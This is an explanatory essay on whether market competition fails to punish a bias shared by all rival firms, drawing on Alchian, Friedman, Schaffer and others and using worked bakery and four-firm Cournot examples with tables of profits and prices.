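# Why market competition may fail to punish a bias that all competing firms share

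## The argument that markets weed out error

Market selection is the process by which profits and losses make some firms grow and others shrink or close. Economists have long used it to defend the convenient assumption that firms choose well. A firm that keeps choosing badly loses money and eventually closes, so the firms that survive should be those that chose well, however their managers reached their decisions. This is probably right for many ordinary mistakes, but it is much less clear what happens when the whole industry makes the same one. Rivals might all take the same tilted advice, meaning advice that leans systematically towards one kind of choice, by accident or by design. The advice might come from a textbook, a consulting firm or, lately, a language model that all of them use. Competition ranks each firm against its rivals, so it is unclear why any firm would lose ground for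 a mistake they all share.

Suppose six bakeries supply a town, and all six follow a rule from the same trade handbook, which is to bake 120 loaves for every 100 they expect to sell. Some spare bread is sensible, since customers who find empty shelves go elsewhere, but 105 loaves would be the most profitable number. A loaf costs £1 to bake, all expenses included, so the bakeries spend £1.20 for each loaf they sell, when they could spend £1.05. Bread sells at £1.30, so every bakery still makes 10 pence on each loaf it sells, and none is in danger.

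These bakeries have a bias, which is a systematic error in one direction rather than mistakes that average out. The bias is shared because all the competitors have it at the same time, though nearly all would be enough. It does not hurt their relative performance, which is how each does compared with its actual rivals, because all six throw away the same share of their bread. Their absolute performance, which is how each does compared with what it could have earned by deciding without the bias, is poor, because each earns 10 pence a loaf when it could have earned 25 at the going price. A bakery that dropped the handbook's rule while the other five kept it would be a corrected firm and would earn the 25 pence, but the town as described has no such bakery.

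### Random travellers and loafing runners

The modern form of the selection argument comes from the economist Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Economists were then arguing over whether businessmen make the cost calculations that textbooks attributed to them. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) quotes Alchian recalling at a conference that he thought both sides had missed the point.

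Alchian starts from uncertainty. Each action a manager could take has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and the spreads of different actions overlap. One venture may have both a higher average return and a higher chance of a heavy loss than another. Neither is then clearly "the maximum", so telling the manager to maximise profits gives no definite guidance.

He therefore turns from the single firm to the economy around it, where firms that realise profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions. One manager may have set a good price after careful study, another out of habit and a third by misreading a column of figures, but if the price is the same, the three do equally well.

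To show how much this can explain without assuming any foresight, Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be without knowing what the travellers think. The travellers still moving were only lucky, though onlookers will be tempted to call them wise. If the petrol stations were on a different road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed course.

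Suppose wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that already used little labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest and a better chance of surviving. After some firms close, the industry uses less labour relative to capital on average, much as if managers had done the textbook calculation of how much labour to use. Alchian concludes that economists can keep using their analytical tools without claiming that managers use them.

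Alchian qualifies the argument that markets correct mistakes by noting that firms earn positive profits if they are better than their actual competitors, even if they are no better than a hypothetical perfect competitor. He compares this to a race in which the award goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf", and adds that there would still be profits in a world of stupid men.

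The two images differ in a way that matters for a shared bias. The travellers face an absolute test: if all of them had bought the same faulty map and taken the same dry road, all would have run out of petrol. In the race, somebody wins however slowly the field runs. A market for bread has something of both but is closer to the race, because people in the town will buy bread from somebody, and if every baker wastes flour, the price can cover the waste. The bakers face an absolute test only when the shared error is so costly that customers give up bread or buy it from another town. This limits how expensive a shared bias can become, but the limit may be high.

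Alchian also separates two things that the loose version of the argument runs together. How common a type of behaviour becomes depends on the probability that it survives once somebody tries it, and also on the probability that somebody tries it at all. One can write this roughly as a product:

prevalence of a behaviour ≈ (chance that a firm tries it) × (chance that it survives, once tried)

For the 105-loaf rule, the second factor is very high, but the first is close to zero as long as every baker trusts the handbook, so their product is also close to zero. He writes that what counts is "the various actions actually tried", since success can only come from those.

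Random error is harmless to this process and may even help it. Alchian points out that if enough people bet at random on a day of eight horse races, somebody will pick all eight winners. In the same way, a large industry of erratic managers is likely to contain a few who are doing the best possible thing. Competition can favor the best guess when bakers guess wildly, some at 90 loaves, some at 105 and some at 140, but not when six careful bakers all choose the same number because they have read the same handbook.

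### From better than rivals to best possible

Milton Friedman (1953) made a stronger claim for the same mechanism in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, which defends judging a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. He observes that leaves on a tree lie as if each had sought out the most sunlight, though they only grow denser where there is more sun. An expert billiard player shoots as if he could solve the equations of motion. Similarly, Friedman argues, firms under a wide range of circumstances behave as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand.

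Friedman defended the hypothesis that firms maximise partly by appealing to selection. He argued that whether a firm's behaviour comes from habit, chance or anything else, the business prospers and acquires the means to expand when that behaviour matches what a well-informed maximiser would do. When it does not, the business tends to lose resources and can keep going only with money from outside. In his view, this "natural selection" helps to validate the hypothesis. He gave even more weight to the many occasions on which economists had used the hypothesis without running into contradiction, though he admitted that this evidence was very hard to document.

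Alchian held that surviving firms have done better than their rivals, whereas Friedman made the stronger claim, in a step that is easy to miss, that they act as though they had found the best course open to them. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, calls Alchian's version "much milder" for this reason. Levallois reads Alchian as closer to Friedman, also trusting that an industry would end up full of maximising firms. Alchian did want to rescue the standard tools of economics, but his 1950 text is hard to reconcile with Levallois's reading. In it he complains that people confuse positive profits with maximised profits, and he warns that an economist may be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on the choices they would have made with perfect foresight.

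The bakeries' rule is not what a well-informed maximiser would choose, so by Friedman's account they should be losing resources. They are not, because no better baker is there to take their customers. The billiard player is a misleading comparison here, because a shot succeeds or fails regardless of how well anyone else plays, whereas a firm's profit depends on a price that its competitors affect. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), an encyclopedia survey of the later research, notes that if no firm maximises profits, the market cannot select one that does.

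Stephen Enke, Alchian's colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, had already tried to close the gap. In *On maximizing profits*, Enke (1951) agreed that it is unreasonable to suppose that each firm acts to maximise profits, and that economists cannot predict what a single firm will do in the short run. But in passages reproduced in Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, he argued that in the long run, where firms compete actively rather than as isolated monopolies, the survivors will tend to be only those that have managed, by luck or skill, "almost or completely, to optimize their position". Other firms will not earn normal profits, the return just sufficient to keep capital in the business. Economists can then predict the behaviour of the whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise profits.

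According to this argument, a mediocre firm can survive for years on a comfortable profit margin when it faces little competition. As competitors expand and cut prices, that margin shrinks until any firm not run in the best possible way loses money.

But some firm has to push the price down that far. In the town with six bakeries, fierce competition can drive the price of bread from £1.30 to £1.20, but it cannot hold the price below £1.20 for long, because every baker would be losing money. The bakers end up with no more than a normal return, as Enke would expect, but their bias remains, and they still bake 120 loaves for every 100 they sell. Alchian had objected to this argument before Enke made it. He wrote that treating positive and maximum profits as the same thing under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption".

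The argument is partly right. With bread at £1.20, a bakery that had corrected the bias would earn 15 pence a loaf above a normal return, while its rivals would earn only a normal return. It could undercut them at a price none of them could match. Because thin margins make a better rival much more dangerous, intense competition may speed up the removal of a shared bias once one firm has corrected it, but competition does not by itself produce such a firm.

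### What selection depends on

Together, these writings imply four conditions for profits and losses to remove a bad decision. Firms must differ in how they make the decision. The difference must affect their profits. Profits must affect which firms grow and which leave the market. And there must be enough time for this to happen.

Even when firms differ, the link from decisions to profits can be weak because luck also affects profits. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, with one player ahead the whole time by chance alone. A firm that has lasted a century may also have survived by chance, and one cannot tell without knowing how many firms started.

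Blume and Easley find two versions of the link from profits to growth or exit in the literature. In the first, a firm that pays for its operations out of past earnings will exhaust them if it keeps making losses. In the second, investors will refuse more money to a loss-making firm that depends on outside capital, and the firm may lose the capital it already has. The second version depends on the investors' judgement, since those with mistaken expectations may go on financing firms that do not maximise profits. It seems to follow that a bank whose loan officers believe in the bakers' handbook would do little to correct the error, and might even regard the one baker with nearly empty shelves at closing time as a poor risk.

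Selection takes time because firms fail and new ones are founded slowly, so the firms observed in a given year may be nowhere near the end of the process, as *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* emphasises. Firms must also stick to their ways in the meantime, since a baker who picks a new rule at random every morning will never go bankrupt because of any particular rule. Tokumaru traces this requirement to the economist Edith Penrose, who objected in 1952 that one cannot assume competition among firms that act at random and without motive, and to Sidney Winter, who argued that selection needs some continuity in what a firm does from one period to the next.

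A shared bias removes the variation that market selection needs. If all six bakeries follow the same rule, that rule produces no difference in profit between them, even if profits respond promptly to decisions, capital flows quickly to whoever earns most, and the process runs for a hundred years. Copying can make this worse, since Alchian himself expected uncertain managers to imitate whatever successful firms appear to have in common.

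Real firms are never identical, and Alchian thought that slight differences would suffice for selection to work. If one baker habitually rounds down and bakes 118 loaves, his costs are 2 pence lower per loaf sold, and over a long enough period firms like his should gain ground. But ordinary luck can easily outweigh a 2-pence advantage. Even when it doesn't, competition can only spread the best rule that some baker has tried so far. How long a shared bias lasts therefore depends on how widely firms' choices vary around it and whether any firm ever makes the better choice.

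This stopping point has a close counterpart in biology. As Levallois explains, Alchian learned his statistics from the methods of Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, who held that natural selection uses up the differences in fitness within a population. Evolution stops when no differences remain, which in Fisher's account happens because the fittest type has spread through the whole population. An industry whose firms share a bias can be just as static because the fitter type never appeared, and someone who looks only at the surviving firms will have trouble telling which happened.

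Meanwhile, competition still weeds out errors that the firms do not share. The bakery with the bad oven closes, and so does the one that signed a ruinous lease. After some decades the town may have six lean, well-managed shops that all throw out the same surplus bread every evening. Their survival is decent evidence that their ovens and leases are sound, but no evidence that the handbook they share is.

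## What happens when every firm makes the same mistake

### How a common loss cancels out

The handbook costs none of the six bakeries its place in the town, and a short equation shows why. Economists took it from evolutionary biology, where it describes how common each type of organism becomes. Metcalfe (1994), in *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process*, used the same principles to model a population of competing firms. For market shares, the equation is:

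change in a firm's share = its share × (its own growth rate − the market's average growth rate)

The average weights each firm by its market share. Suppose a bakery sells 20% of the town's bread and grows by 5% a year while the market as a whole grows by 3%. The gap is 2 points, so the bakery's share rises by about 0.4 percentage points a year. *Levels of structural change* (2020), which applies this equation to Chinese firms and industries, notes that the shares always add up to 100%. A firm can therefore gain share only if another firm loses it.

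Suppose a shared bias takes 3 percentage points off every firm's growth. The bakery grows by 2%, the market does not grow, and the gap is still 2 points. If g is the firm's growth rate, ḡ the average and k the shared loss, then (g − k) − (ḡ − k) = g − ḡ. The loss cancels out whatever its size, as long as the firms stay in business.

Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, derive a version in terms of costs. They assume that all firms sell at the same price and that each one invests a fixed fraction of its profit per unit in new capacity. If λ (lambda) stands for that fraction, a firm grows at the rate λ × (price − unit cost). Putting this into the share equation gives:

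change in a firm's share = its share × λ × (average unit cost − its own unit cost)

The price no longer appears in the formula. If every firm wastes another £5 on each unit, both costs in the bracket rise by £5 and no firm's market share changes. Cantner and colleagues also point out that the standard model can leave out a firm's suppliers as long as they affect all competitors alike. A handbook that every baker reads could be treated as such a supplier.

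The same algebra gives the rate at which an industry improves. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) states Fisher's Principle: when selection works on a population in a constant environment, how fast average behaviour changes depends on how much behaviour varies. In the cost version, average unit cost falls at λ times the variance of unit costs. If every firm has a unit cost of £45, the variance is zero and the average stays at £45, whether the best attainable cost is £44 or £4.

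Real markets follow the equation only loosely. In the studies that Cantner and colleagues review, market share usually moved towards the better firms weakly or not at all. A study of the Italian steel industry found no convincing sign of the process, while a study of the narrower market for compact cars in Germany found rather compelling evidence of it. One reason may be that an industry in the official statistics contains many separate markets. But this weakness doesn't support the idea that competition will remove a shared bias, because if market share moves only slowly between firms with visibly different costs, it should move even less between firms with the same costs.

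### Four firms that each waste £5 a unit

The share equation leaves out how much the firms earn and what their customers pay. The Cournot model, a standard textbook model, includes both. Each firm chooses how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price settles at the level that sells the total. The numbers below are imaginary, so the results calculated from them are not evidence about any real industry.

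Four firms make the same product. The price in pounds is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs £40 to make. A firm maximises its profit by subtracting its unit cost and its rivals' output from 100 and producing half of what is left. When all four do this, each produces 12 units, the total is 48 and the price is £52. Each firm makes a profit of £12 per unit, or £144 in total.

Now all four firms adopt a wasteful practice that raises their unit cost to £45. Each firm cuts its output to 11 units, so total output falls to 44 and the price rises to £56. Each firm's profit falls by £23 to £121, but its performance relative to the others is unchanged, and it still has a quarter of the market.

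Customers bear most of the loss. They pay £4 more per unit, which covers four-fifths of the waste, and they buy less. The difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay falls by £184, while the four firms together lose £92.

A firm that made this mistake alone would lose far more. If three firms kept their unit cost at £40 and one let it rise to £45, the price would be only £53, and the wasteful firm would earn £64 instead of £144. The mistake therefore costs a firm £80 if no rival makes it, compared with £23 if they all do. Intuitions about competition may mislead people here mainly because people imagine a wasteful firm among efficient rivals, where the penalty is severe.

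Some evidence from outside the example supports this difference. RBB Economics' *Cost Pass Through Report*, a consultancy's review, concludes that firms typically pass on less of a cost change to customers when it affects only one firm than when it affects the whole industry. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2022) separated firm-specific, regional and industry-wide cost changes in American oil refining during the fracking boom, and found that refiners passed on anywhere from almost none to all of a change, depending on its kind.

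When more firms compete, customers can end up paying even more of the cost. With nine firms instead of four, the price in the example would rise by £4.50 for every £5 of shared waste. RBB Economics also expects firms to pass on more of an industry-wide cost as a market becomes more fragmented, although this depends on how demand responds to price.

The straight-line demand in the example also guarantees that the firms lose profit, which is not true of every demand curve. According to *Effects of Cost Changes on Oligopolists' Profits*, a cost increase that hits every firm in a Cournot market can raise the profits of some of them, or even all. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces the industry's sales by only 0.5%. Four firms with unit costs of £40 would then charge £80. If waste raises their costs to £45, the price rises to £90 and each firm earns about 6% more than before. If they all adopted the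 wasteful practice in the same year, their managers would have some reason to think it had worked. But a firm that dropped the practice while the others kept it would increase its profit by about 16%.

### One firm drops the mistake

The best reply on behalf of Alchian and Friedman is that a firm can raise its profit by correcting a bias its rivals still share. Suppose one of the four firms gets its unit cost back to £40 while its rivals stay at £45. It now makes 15 units while each rival makes 10, and the price is £55, so it earns £225 and each rival earns £100. It also earns more than the £144 it would have earned in an industry without the bias, because its rivals' waste keeps the price up.

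The incentive doesn't disappear once the first firm has taken it.

| Firms that have corrected | Profit of each corrected firm | Profit of each biased firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | £121 | £56 |
| 1 | £225 | £100 | £55 |
| 2 | £196 | £81 | £54 |
| 3 | £169 | £64 | £53 |
| 4 | £144 | – | £52 |

The first firm to correct the bias gains £104 in profit, the second gains £96 (from £100 to £196), the third gains £88 and the last gains £80. Customers get a lower price each time. Because correcting is profitable whatever the other firms do, once one firm has found the better method, the rest have a financial reason to adopt it.

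Formal models support the reply too. Blume and Easley describe work by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which firms expand out of past earnings, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. The earnings of profit-maximising firms grow fastest, and these firms eventually dominate the market.

But none of this happens until one firm corrects the bias. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) considers a population of rational and non-rational traders and derives that the rational share, x, changes at the rate x × (1 − x) × (the rational type's advantage in performance). If x is zero, the rate is zero, however large the advantage would be. The paper separately analyses the advantage rational traders have when they are rare, which corresponds to the position of a lone corrected firm. In the four-firm industry, that firm would earn £125 more than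 each of its rivals, but the gain is hypothetical until a firm makes the correction.

The equation also gives a rough idea of how long the change might take. Suppose each pound of profit per unit leads a firm to add 1% to its capacity every year. A firm with a £5 cost advantage then grows 5 percentage points a year faster than its rivals. If it starts with a quarter of the market, it needs about 22 years to reach half. If it starts with 1%, it needs about 92 years. The 1% growth figure is a guess, and outside investors could make growth much faster, but a profitable correction might still take longer than most managers' careers to spread.

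Alchian and Friedman's reply also assumes that a firm that makes better decisions earns more than its rivals, which is true for plain waste but not for every kind of bias. Even if none of the four firms changes its mind, something else might still end the waste.

### A newcomer without the bias

The better firm could be a new entrant. Alchian allowed for this when he wrote that the economist's prediction might come true through "a set of new firms", without any existing firm changing its behavior.

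Suppose a fifth firm considers joining the four wasteful ones. It would have to pay a fixed cost of £130 however much it sells, while the four paid off theirs long ago. If the newcomer makes each unit for £40, it earns about £178 before the fixed cost and £48 after. The price falls to about £53, and each established firm's profit drops from £121 to £69.

A newcomer that copied the wasteful practice would earn only £84 before its fixed cost, so it would lose £46. In an industry free of the bias, even an efficient fifth firm would earn only £100 before that cost and lose £30. The shared waste therefore makes entry profitable, but only for a firm without the waste. If such firms appear regularly, a shared bias should not last long.

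New firms that don't share the mistake may be rare. People who found a bakery have often worked in one, and they may have learned the handbook's rule there. The rate at which new firms of any kind appear has also fallen in the United States. Walsh (2021) attributes a substantial part of that fall to slower population growth since the 1980s, which is unrelated to how well existing firms are run.

Shared ownership can also discourage entry. *Free entry* (2024) models markets in which the same investors hold stakes in several competing firms and finds that, in most relevant cases, more of this overlap reduces entry. The four-firm industry illustrates the motive. An investor who owned all four firms would gain £48 by setting up the newcomer but lose about £206 in profits at the others. This investor would do better to correct the four existing firms, but would first have to know that something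 was wrong with them.

A good newcomer may not grow much even after it has opened. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) followed a representative group of independent American businesses founded in 2004 through their first eight years. The more productive ones were likelier to survive, but productivity only modestly explained which firms closed. Profitability was barely related to either growth or survival, which fits poorly with the cost version of the share equation, where profit makes a firm grow. Selection among the new firms was also weaker in more concentrated sectors, which would include an industry with only four firms.

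### Substitutes and imports

Customers may also be able to buy from sellers who don't share the mistake. In the town with six bakeries, they could eat rice instead, or buy bread that a lorry brings in from the next county. The handbook's rule doesn't put any of the six at a disadvantage against the others, because they all bear its cost, but it does put them at a disadvantage against outside sellers, who don't.

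An importer affects the four firms only if it undercuts them. Suppose it offers unlimited amounts of their product at a fixed price. An offer at £60 makes no difference, because the firms already charge £56. If the importer charges £54, they have to match it, and each firm's profit falls from £121 to £103.50. All four still waste £5 a unit and have equal market shares.

At £44, however, the importer sells for less than it costs the biased firms to produce, and all four close. Four unbiased firms would have survived at that price, earning £56 each, but at £39 they would have closed too. Only an import price between £40 and £45 would close biased firms but not unbiased ones, and the width of that range equals the waste per unit. A small shared bias could therefore last for decades without foreign prices entering the range, while a large one is much more vulnerable.

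When every firm in a sector makes the same mistake, selection works between sectors rather than between firms. The common loss leaves the firms' shares of their sector unchanged, but it slows the sector's growth relative to the rest of the economy. *Levels of structural change* applies the share equation to whole sectors of the Chinese economy in the same form as to single firms, comparing each sector's growth with the economy's average.

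Evidence that outside competition has this effect is thin. *Levels of structural change* cites research finding that China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 raised productivity growth, especially in regions and sectors that relied more on exports and foreign investment. That fits the argument, but the firms could also have become more productive by learning from foreigners or buying better machines. Cantner and colleagues mention a study finding that market shares in German manufacturing moved towards productive firms more strongly after reunification in 1990 than before. More intense competition may have been the reason, but a follow-up study did not confirm the result.

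Foreign rivals also help correct the mistake only if they learnt their trade from a different source. If the handbook has been translated and foreign bakers follow it too, the price of an imported loaf includes the cost of the same waste.

### When the same rule costs some firms more

We have assumed so far that the shared bias costs every firm the same amount. In practice, it will hurt some firms more than others. One baker may recover part of what he spent on his stale loaves by selling them to a pig farmer, while another has to pay someone to take them away.

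*Cost Variations in a Differentiated Good Oligopoly* (2023) splits a change in firms' costs into a change in the average, with the spread between firms held fixed, and a change in the spread, with the average held fixed. For the bakeries, the handbook's rule raises the average cost across the trade, and selection can act only on the spread.

Suppose the wasteful practice adds £3, £4, £6 and £7 to the unit costs of the firms in the four-firm industry. The average unit cost is still £45, so the price is still £56 and customers are no better off. But the firms now earn £169, £144, £100 and £81, and their market shares range from about 30% down to 20%, so market selection can again favour the firms that waste less.

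However, it does not reduce the bias itself. The firm that gains most follows the wasteful practice as closely as the firm that loses most, but happens to suffer less from it. If it keeps gaining market share, the industry's average unit cost falls from £45 towards £43 but no further, and that £43 still includes £3 of waste. In the town, the bakery near the pig farm would take over the bread trade while still baking 120 loaves for every 100 it sells. Other bakers might conclude from its success that they should open shops near pig farms.

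If costs differ because some firms follow the rule less strictly, like the baker who rounds down to 118 loaves, the outcome is better. Selection then favours such firms, which reduces the bias itself.

### Insolvency

The last possibility is that the bias wastes enough money to push firms into losses. Suppose the established firms must also each cover a fixed cost of £130 a year. Without the bias, each would earn £144 before that cost and keep £14. With it, each earns £121 and loses £9, which it cannot sustain for long. Friedman's claim that badly run firms lose resources now holds in this industry.

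The losses stop after one of the four firms closes, even though the survivors have not changed their methods. The other three expand to 13.75 units each, the price rises to £58.75, and each earns about £59 after its fixed cost. The bias does not determine which firm closes, because all four share it equally. The firm that closes is probably the one with the least cash or the bank least willing to keep lending.

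The survivors now earn about four times the £14 each firm would have kept if all four had decided well, and customers pay 13% more than they would have without the bias. Someone who looked only at the accounts after the closure would think the industry had been through hard times, lost a weak firm and was now thriving.

Insolvency alone would eliminate the bias only if the waste were so expensive that even the last remaining firm, with the whole market to itself, could not cover its fixed cost. In this industry, that would take about £37 of waste on a product that should cost £40. Few firms are likely to waste that much.

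Insolvency does more to punish the bias when one firm has corrected it. If one of the four gets its unit cost back to £40, it makes £95 after its fixed cost and its three rivals lose £30 each, so this time only biased firms are in danger of closing. But the closures again stop early. Once one of the three has closed, the other two make about £26 each and can stay open without correcting the bias, while the corrected firm makes £176. The corrected firm then has to win the rest of the market by growing.

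Governments may also prevent the closures. *Levels of structural change* notes that China's four-trillion-yuan stimulus after the 2008 financial crisis may have kept many struggling firms in business longer, especially state-owned ones.

A bias about rare disasters is probably different, because the losses come all at once instead of in small yearly amounts. If the handbook told bakers not to insure against floods, all six would look a little more efficient than properly insured bakers until a flood came, and then they might all close in the same week. Even then, the bias could return if the founders of the next six bakeries had read the same handbook.

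### When the bias lasts and when it goes

In this industry, £5 of shared waste can last indefinitely if the four firms and any potential entrants learnt the trade from the same source, and if no outsider sells a good substitute for less than £45. The firms' profitability makes little difference, because if profits are too thin, some firms close until the rest can afford the waste again.

Competition removes the waste from a shared mistake when one firm, existing or new, stops making the mistake and can use the extra profit to win sales. It also removes the waste, along with the firms, when an outsider's price falls below their unit cost. If the mistake costs some firms more than others, competition may remove part of the waste, but no more than the difference between the average firm's loss and that of the firm that happens to lose least.

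The number of competitors matters less than one might expect, although a larger number makes it more likely that one of them will try something else. If none does, then with forty firms instead of four, customers would pay £4.88 of every £5 wasted, and each firm would keep its 2.5% market share.

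## When the firm that is right does not get ahead

When one of the four firms stopped wasting £5 a unit, it overtook its rivals at once. Waste is an easy case for the selection argument because a firm that stops wasting money lowers only its own costs. But many business mistakes concern how much to produce or what to charge, and those decisions also change what rivals earn. A firm that corrects such a mistake can help its rivals more than itself.

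### Firms that misjudge their costs

For the same four firms, the price in pounds is 100 minus total output, and a unit costs £40 to make. Part of that £40 is wear on the machines, which managers have to estimate because nobody bills them for it. Suppose they all rely on a trade handbook that understates the wear, so they believe a unit costs £35. They waste nothing, and a unit still costs £40, but each firm makes 13 units instead of 12 because it expects a bigger profit on each one. The price drops from £52 to £48, and each firm earns £104 instead of the £144 it would have earned if all four had known the true cost.

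Then one manager measures the wear properly. Her rivals are making 39 units between them, so her most profitable output is 10.5 units, and cutting back to that level raises the price to £50.50. Her firm's profit rises from £104 to £110.25. But each rival still sells 13 units, now at the higher price, so its profit rises from the same £104 to £136.50, and her firm now earns the least.

That is before the rivals react. They still believe a unit costs £35, and they expand because the corrected firm is producing less. Once every firm has adjusted to the others, each rival makes 14 units, the corrected firm makes 9, and the price is £49. The corrected firm now earns £81, less than it earned while it was wrong, and each rival earns £126. The mistake helps the rivals because it makes them unwilling to cut output, so the corrected firm has to cut instead.

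How much this matters depends on what the market rewards. All four firms make the same profit on each unit they sell, so a lender who compares profit margins will treat them alike. But the corrected firm's market share has fallen from 25% to about 18%, so a lender who compares total profits will rank it last, and so will a board that watches market share.

The opposite mistake raises every firm's profit. If the handbook overstates the wear and all four managers believe that a unit costs £45, each firm makes only 11 units and the price is £56. Each earns £176, compared with £144 if everybody knew the truth. The firms hold back output much as a cartel would, but without any agreement, and customers pay more as a result. A firm that corrects this mistake produces more, which takes profit from its rivals.

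| What all four believe a unit costs | Profit of each firm | Corrected firm / each rival, before rivals react | Corrected firm / each rival, after rivals react |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35 | £104 | £110.25 / £136.50 | £81 / £126 |
| £40 (the truth) | £144 | – | – |
| £45 | £176 | £182.25 / £148.50 | £225 / £150 |

Market selection therefore works against the £45 belief if somebody corrects it. The firms as a group are better off if nobody does, because each goes back to earning £144 once all four have corrected it. The first firm to do so gains only £6.25, so a manager who expects her rivals to follow quickly has good reason to leave the handbook unchanged. A larger shared mistake would earn the firms even more, £225 each if they all believed that a unit cost £62.50. Rent-pricing software that recommends high rents to competing landlords could work in the same way.

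### Getting ahead by hurting rivals more

The £35 belief is an example of a more general result. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's claim about survival can fail when firms have market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the price. A firm may give up some profit in a way that costs its profit-maximising rivals even more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised its own profit, but more likely to survive than its rivals. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful".

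Suppose that every firm in the four-firm industry knows the true cost and makes 12 units, and then one firm raises its output to 15. The price falls to £49. The expanding firm's profit falls by £9, from £144 to £135, while each rival's falls by £36, to £108. The firm need not intend to hurt its rivals, because a manager who mistakenly believed that a unit cost £34 would also have chosen 15 units.

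*Economic Darwinism* (Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen, 2006) sets out Schaffer's test for whether a behaviour shared by all firms will last. It lasts if a single firm that deviates from it can never earn more than the others. This is the same as asking how firms would behave if each cared only about its profit relative to its rivals' profits.

Since all four firms sell at the same price and have the same unit cost, the test is simple to apply:

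deviating firm's lead over a rival = (price − £40) × (its output − the rival's output)

When the price is above £40, the firm that produces most earns most, and when it is below £40, the firm that produces least loses least. If three firms make 15 units each and the fourth makes x, the price is 55 − x and the fourth firm's profit lead over each of the others is −(x − 15)², which is never positive. No other common output prevents a firm from getting ahead by producing a different amount. At 15 units each, the price is £40 and no firm makes a profit. This is the textbook competitive outcome, where price equals the cost of making one more unit. Schaffer found the same outcome for two firms.

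Four managers would choose 15 units each if they all believed that a unit cost £25. So if firms grow according to how they rank in total profit, competition could push this industry away from an accurate belief about cost and towards a £15 error. Customers would benefit, since they would buy at cost.

The effect weakens as the number of firms grows, because each firm then has less influence on the price. Ranking by profit favours an underestimate of cost only while the price stays above the true cost. In this industry, the shared error can therefore be at most £60 divided by the number of firms, which is £15 with four firms, £5 with twelve and £1.50 with forty. If forty firms all believed that a unit cost £35, the price would fall to about £37 and every unit would lose money. A manager who knew the true cost would stop producing and wait, and her firm would do better than its rivals.

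Factors other than market power can also hold back a better firm. In Blume and Easley's model, firms use past earnings to grow, and prices shift as they do. How profitable one kind of firm is compared with another then depends on how much capital each kind already has. The process may not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

### Copying the most profitable rival

Alchian expected uncertain managers to copy successful firms, and copying leads to the same place as spite. Vega Redondo (1996), in *The evolution of walrasian behavior*, studied firms that choose how much to produce by mimicking whoever has been successful, and that occasionally experiment. In the long run, all of them produce the competitive output. ("Walrasian" is the economists' word for that outcome, after Léon Walras.)

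The four firms can show how this happens. Each starts at 12 units, and occasionally one tries one more. The others compare profits and copy the most profitable firm.

| Output of the other three | Output tried | Price | Profit of the firm that tried it | Profit of each other firm | Profit of each firm once all copy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | £51 | £143 | £132 | £104 |
| 13 | 14 | £47 | £98 | £91 | £56 |
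| 14 | 15 | £43 | £45 | £42 | £0 |
| 15 | 16 | £39 | −£16 | −£15 | nobody copies it |

At every step the firms copy a real success, and they all end up poorer. Experiments with lower output don't reverse the decline. If all four are making 13 units and one tries 12, its profit rises from £104 to £108, but the others now earn £117. Because the firm is earning less than its rivals, even though it earns more than before, nobody copies it and it goes back to 13.

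A firm that calculates its best output instead of copying the most profitable firm does no better when its rivals are imitators. Schipper (2002), in *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly*, modelled a market with both kinds of firm, in which optimisers choose the most profitable reply to what the others produced last time. He describes the paper as a failed attempt to prove Friedman's conjecture. In the long run the imitators are better off than the optimisers, and this seems to hold even when the optimisers are somewhat more sophisticated. In the four-firm industry, three imitators making 13 units each earn £136.50 apiece, while the optimiser's best reply of 10.5 units earns it only £110.25, so the imitators have no reason to copy it.

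Schipper takes this to suggest that imitators would drive optimisers out of the market. That goes a little further than the model, which compares profits and doesn't include bankruptcy. An optimiser earning £110 a year can stay in business indefinitely. It would disappear only if capital flowed to the firms with the largest profits, or if its owners replaced the manager for trailing the industry. Schipper points out that executives' pay often depends partly on whether their firm's shares beat a market index.

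Imitation may not be essential either. Sloth and Whitta-Jacobsen object that a dismissed manager's successor does not simply copy a more successful manager, and usually has her own ideas. In their model, the worst performers switch to an arbitrary new behavior, and the industry still spends most of its time in the state that passes Schaffer's test. They also show that the pattern extends beyond output, with selection producing even more of an activity than ordinary self-interest would when it harms other firms, and even less when it benefits them. In *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Schipper (2004) extended the imitation result to contests for a prize, the use of common resources and some kinds of price competition.

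However, *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) proved that, in theory, the result no longer holds if one firm has even slightly lower fixed costs than the others, as long as firms can change their output in small enough steps.

Suppose one of the four firms pays £5 less rent than the others and cuts its output from 15 units to 14. The price rises to £41, and each rival earns £15. The firm earns £14 from its sales, but the £5 saved on rent brings its profit to £19. The rivals see only that the firm making 14 units did best, so they copy it, and the industry drifts away from the competitive output. In the long run, every output level that all the firms could share occurs some of the time. In the paper's simulations of firms that experimented 10% or 20% of the time, one firm's small cost advantage raised profits by more than 35%. But people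 playing the same game in the laboratory competed just as hard with the advantage as without it.

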